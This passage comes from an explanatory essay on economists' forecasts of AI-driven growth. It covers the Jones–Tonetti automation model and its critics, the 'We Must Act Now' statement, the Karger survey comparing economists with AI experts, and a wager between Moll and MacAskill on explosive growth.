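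They then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates. In American private business, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Improving machines at the tasks they already do soon adds little to growth, because the tasks that people still do limit output. Sustained growth has therefore come from automating more tasks.

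These estimates rest on weak data. No ready record exists of which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic". They also assumed that firms automate tasks on which labour is unusually expensive. They mark their March 2026 figures as preliminary, and the figures have already changed. The abstract of the February version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put a similar gap between machines and other sources of productivity at 5 points or more.

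In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let automation produce ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last of the weak links. Jones and Tonetti stress how slow even this scenario is. The gap between the two results is more striking, because both come from the same model with the same weak links and differ in how fast automation proceeds.

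In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) criticised an earlier version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Coey accepted the exercise as an account of past growth but doubted that it would change any AI optimist's mind, because the model contains little specific to AI. All ideas belong to a single stock that improves every task, so firms cannot direct research at the bottlenecks that hold them back most, and AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. The model also estimates how research works from decades when scientists had no such help from AI. Coey suggested adding a stock of "digital workers" that grows through investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour.

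That last change is less radical than it looks, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task. A digital worker therefore resembles a machine that improves very quickly at many tasks at once, which the computer-industry projection partly captures. The objection that innovation would target bottlenecks is more fundamental, because it gives a reason why the slowest tasks might not stay slow. Coey conceded that "it takes a model to beat a model", but did not build the alternative model.

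A second critic disagreed mainly about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, reports that the paper's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Both figures are far above anything in the growth surveys of the 2010s.

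### How far the subject spread

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at the Stanford lab also ran a two-week course on the subject in August 2025. Thirty-two of its 48 students were taking or about to start doctorates in economics. Philip Trammell, who had surveyed the field with Korinek in 2020, gave most of the lectures. The lab did not run the course again in summer 2026.

In December 2025 the lab published a collection of 21 essays on transformative AI for a wider audience. Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025) lists contributors including the labour economist David Autor, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief financial officer and Anthropic's chief of staff. Many of the economists, including Athey, Scott Morton, Joseph Stiglitz, Betsey Stevenson, Korinek and Agrawal, had also written for the NBER volume, so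 counting publications exaggerates how many economists had taken up the subject.

Some economists had moved closer to AI companies. Restrepo joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025, as he disclosed in his chapter. By July 2026 Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and the economist Tom Cunningham was working at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Such posts give economists a better view of what AI can do, but they also mean that some of the people describing its importance work for or advise a firm that sells it.

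Outside this circle, the profession's habits changed more slowly. The Economist observed in June 2026 that the NBER would probably hold more conferences on health care than on AI that year. The comparison helps correct the impression left by one well-publicised workshop, but it partly reflects history. The NBER has permanent programmes on health and on ageing, with their own researchers and publications, while AI shares a project with digitisation. Work on AI also appears at meetings on other subjects. The number of conferences reflects economists' established commitments and does not measure how likely they think transformative AI is.

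### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Agrawal and Cunningham released a short statement with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) prints its three claims. The first is that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The second is that this could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as big gains in living standards. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

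The word "may" commits a signer only to a possibility worth taking seriously, and the second claim is hedged again with "could". Someone could consistently sign while giving radically more powerful AI a 20% chance within ten years and an economic transformation a 20% chance if it comes, which puts the chance of both at 4%. Someone who thinks both are nearly certain could also sign. The third claim has no such hedge. It excludes people who think the chance is too small to justify doing anything, and it goes further than the NBER volume, which could not include policy recommendations under the bureau's rules. But people who think a transformation is unlikely can still want to prepare for it, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect.

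The signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which reported nearly 2,000 signatures two days after the release. Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026). But people chose whether to sign, and nobody knows how many declined, so the total cannot show what economists in general expect. Korinek's business school, UVA Darden (2026), presented the statement as one contribution to an "unsettled debate" about the pace and scale of change.

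Acemoglu's signature attracted attention because his estimate of AI's effect on productivity had been so small. Signing was consistent with that estimate, which concerns AI similar to existing systems, because the statement concerns radically more powerful AI. In his comment for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), he welcomed the call to "redirect AI" so that it carries fewer risks and benefits workers, and he did not forecast growth. Lichtenberg reports that recent advances had made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption.

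## How far economists' forecasts differ from those of AI forecasters

Forecasts show when someone expects powerful AI and how much growth they expect from it, which a signature on "We Must Act Now" does not. An unconditional forecast is what a person expects all things considered, and a conditional forecast is what they expect if AI reaches a stated level. Economists differ on both kinds from the AI researchers, company staff and forecasting groups who expect the fastest change, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on whose forecasts one counts.

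### Two camps

In late 2025, Cunningham gathered published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Ten of the 14 studies in his table predicted that AI would add at most 1.5 percentage points a year. He contrasted the economists with "AI insiders", who expected far more growth, possibly as much as 30% a year, according to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Moll and Imas (2026) quote some of the boldest forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that annual growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade.

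Both groups of figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The International Monetary Fund and European Central Bank studies in the table use Acemoglu's formula, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses his assumption that firms will profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks, so these three do not independently confirm his small estimate. Among the high figures, Korinek and Suh's 18% is for a scenario in which machines can do all work. The 30% from the research group Epoch is also a model's output, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally predict average American growth of 30% over the next ten years.

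Cunningham thought the camps differed mainly over how capable AI would become, and much less over how quickly firms would adopt it or how well it could replace people's services. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and dispute it. Cunningham's view is plausible, since Acemoglu reached very different numbers from Korinek and Suh by assuming very different AI capabilities. But published forecasts cannot settle the question, because few forecasters also publish what they would expect if their assumptions about AI capabilities were wrong.

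### A survey with three scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Respondents divided their probability among three descriptions of AI in 2030.

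| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving taxis anywhere people can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

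AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents could assume that firms would take a long time to use it.

The economists' median unconditional forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year, both for the years to 2030 and for the late 2040s. That is slightly above the 2.4% of recent years and well above the two official long-run projections that Karger and colleagues compare it with, 1.3% and 1.6%. The AI experts' median forecast was 2.5% for the first period and 3.0% for the second. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median forecasts for growth around 2050 were 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts, all far below 30%.

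If AI progresses rapidly, economists and AI experts also expect the same TFP growth around 2050, with a median forecast of 2.5% a year. That is below the 3% to 5% at which economists would call AI transformative, even though this scenario assumes AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Both groups expected larger effects on work. In the same scenario, economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI experts expected it to fall to 54%.

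Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason capable AI would add so little growth, with electrification and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs. Benjamin Jones's work on bottlenecks in research is directly relevant to that difference.

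The sample is a serious weakness. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and Karger and colleagues then dropped some who did not meet their criteria. The researchers tried to recruit Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of these are among the 69. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers by experience and region changed little, but it cannot correct for differences in people's interest in the subject.

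The "AI experts" also do not closely resemble the insiders in Cunningham's collection. Twenty-five of the 52 worked on AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations. The other 27 came from random samples of research and engineering staff at AI companies, whereas the boldest published forecasts come from executives and essayists. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, may have pulled answers towards those rates. A collection of published forecasts probably overrepresents people who expect upheaval, since they have more reason to write about it. These choices explain part of the difference between a gap of tens of points and a gap of two points.

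### About the AI or about the economics?

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's explanation by breaking down the variance (spread) of the economists' forecasts. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one, so that progress was either rapid or less than rapid. With these two scenarios, forecasts of growth to 2030 vary for four reasons.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
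| Each economist is unsure how fast the economy would grow within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists expect different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement. Disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring is about 50 times as large as disagreement about whether AI will reach that level. The result is much the same when the AI experts are added to the economists.

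Karger and colleagues use two invented forecasters to show that the method can detect disagreement about AI progress when it affects growth forecasts. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it does not. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%, respectively. Their overall growth expectations are 4.4% and 2.8%, and most of that difference comes from the probabilities they give to rapid progress. In this example, disagreement about those probabilities makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about the effects of AI makes up 3%.

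The real figure is as low as 0.3% partly because the economists expected AI to make so little difference. The published variances imply that they expected average growth to 2030 to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. Even if half of them had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain it would not come, their disagreement about AI would have made up less than a tenth of the variance. Their actual views on AI did differ, with a quarter giving rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less and another quarter giving it 20% or more. The breakdown is therefore better evidence that they expected small effects than that they agreed about the technology.

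A comparison between the groups is more direct evidence against Cunningham's explanation. Economists and AI experts gave similar median probabilities of rapid AI progress, 10% and 15%, but the AI experts expected 1.5 times as much growth if it happened. His explanation may still hold for the insiders with the boldest forecasts, who could be imagining machines well beyond the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even people who chose the same scenario may have pictured different abilities, though they think, based on the written answers, that this had a limited effect.

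Some later evidence fits Cunningham's view better. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. So the two groups disagreed about how capable AI would become, but shared a view of how its capabilities would affect the economy. However, neither group consisted of economists, and the link concerns unemployment, not growth.

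Forecasts also depend on whether a scenario describes what AI can do or what it actually does. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) models an extreme case in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth then rises to 15% a year. The economists in the Karger survey expected growth of 3.3% a year up to 2030 from AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. That AI is at least as capable as the AI in the extreme case, but the economists could assume that much of its ability would go unused.

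### How the forecasts have moved

The median Metaculus date for advanced AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited moved 30 years earlier between 2020 and late 2024. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. AI researchers as a profession have been more cautious. In a survey of 2,778 of them that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047.

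There is no comparable series of dates for economists, so the nearest substitute is the probability they give to rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members answered a shorter version of the Karger survey in February 2026. The table lists the original survey's median first, then the panel's.

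| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 10%, 20% | 15%, 23% | 10%, 15% |
| Unconditional growth around 2050 | 2.5%, 3.0% | 3.0%, 3.0% | 2.5%, 2.5% |
| Growth around 2050 if progress is rapid | 3.5%, 4.0% | 5.3%, 6.0% | 4.0%, 3.4% |

The panel's economists gave rapid progress twice the probability that economists in the original survey did. Opinions may have shifted, but the panel consists of different people, so the difference could equally reflect who took part. When the panel began, 79% of its economists were professors, and their median citation count was 2,200. Their seniority makes it less likely that the original survey overstated economists' openness to rapid progress by recruiting too many junior ones. Even the panel's AI experts gave a much lower probability (23%) than the AI Futures Project, although the experts answered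 nine months earlier and the rapid scenario also requires capable robots.

Davidson found an earlier survey with an unconditional growth forecast of 2.1% a year, but it is a poor baseline because it did not mention AI. The 2.1% is also for output per person, while the later 2.5% is for total output in one country, so the small difference between them shows little.

The closest earlier figures for AI experts and superforecasters come from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The AI experts' median was 25% and the superforecasters' was 5%, according to Asterisk Magazine. After the two groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for explaining them well, the AI experts' median was unchanged and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%.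 In a follow-up, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours on one another's arguments, and their views did not converge either.

Economists' conditional forecasts cannot be compared with earlier ones, because none of the previous surveys that Karger and colleagues review asked economists how much growth they would expect from a stated level of AI.

Two polls of leading American economists give a rougher idea of change. In the first, the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked whether ten years of using AI would lead to substantially faster growth in income per person over the two decades after that. Barry Eichengreen's comment, "Between 2033 and 2053?", dates this poll to 2023. In 2025 the center asked about the next ten years instead. Acemoglu's comments softened a little between the polls. In 2023 he saw no evidence that firms could use language models effectively in production, and in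 2025 he spoke of "huge uncertainty" and allowed that future capabilities could be much better. Most respondents to the later poll agreed on the direction of AI's effect but were unsure of its size. Neither poll defined "substantial", so an economist who expected growth to rise from 2% to 3% and one who expected 30% could both agree.

Later in 2026, most of those surveyed still did not expect a take-off. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that about 80% of each group in a Forecasting Research Institute survey that spring thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like that of 2026. At the end of November, macroeconomists forecast continued growth and little risk of an early recession, and thought a collapse in AI-related spending was the most likely cause of the next one (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). These forecasts are short-range,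 but they show that macroeconomists were treating AI partly as an investment boom that might end. In the same week, Wolfers (2026) wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that the United States was still waiting for AI's productivity boom.

### Fast AI without double-digit growth

Cunningham's explanation does not fit Moll and Imas. In September 2026, they called themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and thought the explosion in capabilities that technologists had predicted was already happening. Yet they considered growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and called 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They did not offer this baseline as a forecast, but it is about twice the growth that the median economist in the Karger survey expected, and more than that economist expected even if AI progressed rapidly.

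They advise people to think about how rich a country will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Benjamin Jones used similar arithmetic against Davidson. Both arguments are weak in the same way, because a result that is hard to imagine can still happen.

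Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace workers. But they argue that five assumptions must all hold:

1. Firms automate quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting to goods and services that still need people or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
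4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The condition about spending restates the weak-links argument. The condition about research is more doubtful as a requirement, because Korinek and Suh's model reaches growth of 18% without it. The five conditions are also linked, because AI that automated research could design the robots needed for the rest of the economy. All five are therefore more likely to hold than if they were independent.

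An earlier article, AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, in effect gives the best reply. It assumes no new technologies and no self-improving AI. It argues that AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work, because the machinery it would need is fairly easy to build. Using American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, it calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. If that is right, explosive growth in physical output does not depend on automated research. But the calculation starts from full automation, so it cannot show how soon firms would automate fully. Physical output is also only part of GDP, and its share of spending would shrink as goods became cheap. The speed of automation and what people would spend their money on remain in dispute.

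Moll had already bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, agreed that August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

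At 4:1 odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, since 0.2 × $240,000 equals 0.8 × $60,000. One side presumably puts the chance above 20% and the other below it, but their estimates could be as close as 25% and 15%. People betting on growth for their own gain may need to think the chance is quite a bit higher than 20%, because they would collect when everyone was much richer and an extra dollar mattered less. MacAskill's winnings, however, would go to charity. The bet is also an incomplete test of the essay, because if growth reached 12% a year, Moll would win the money even though he and Imas had been wrong about double digits.
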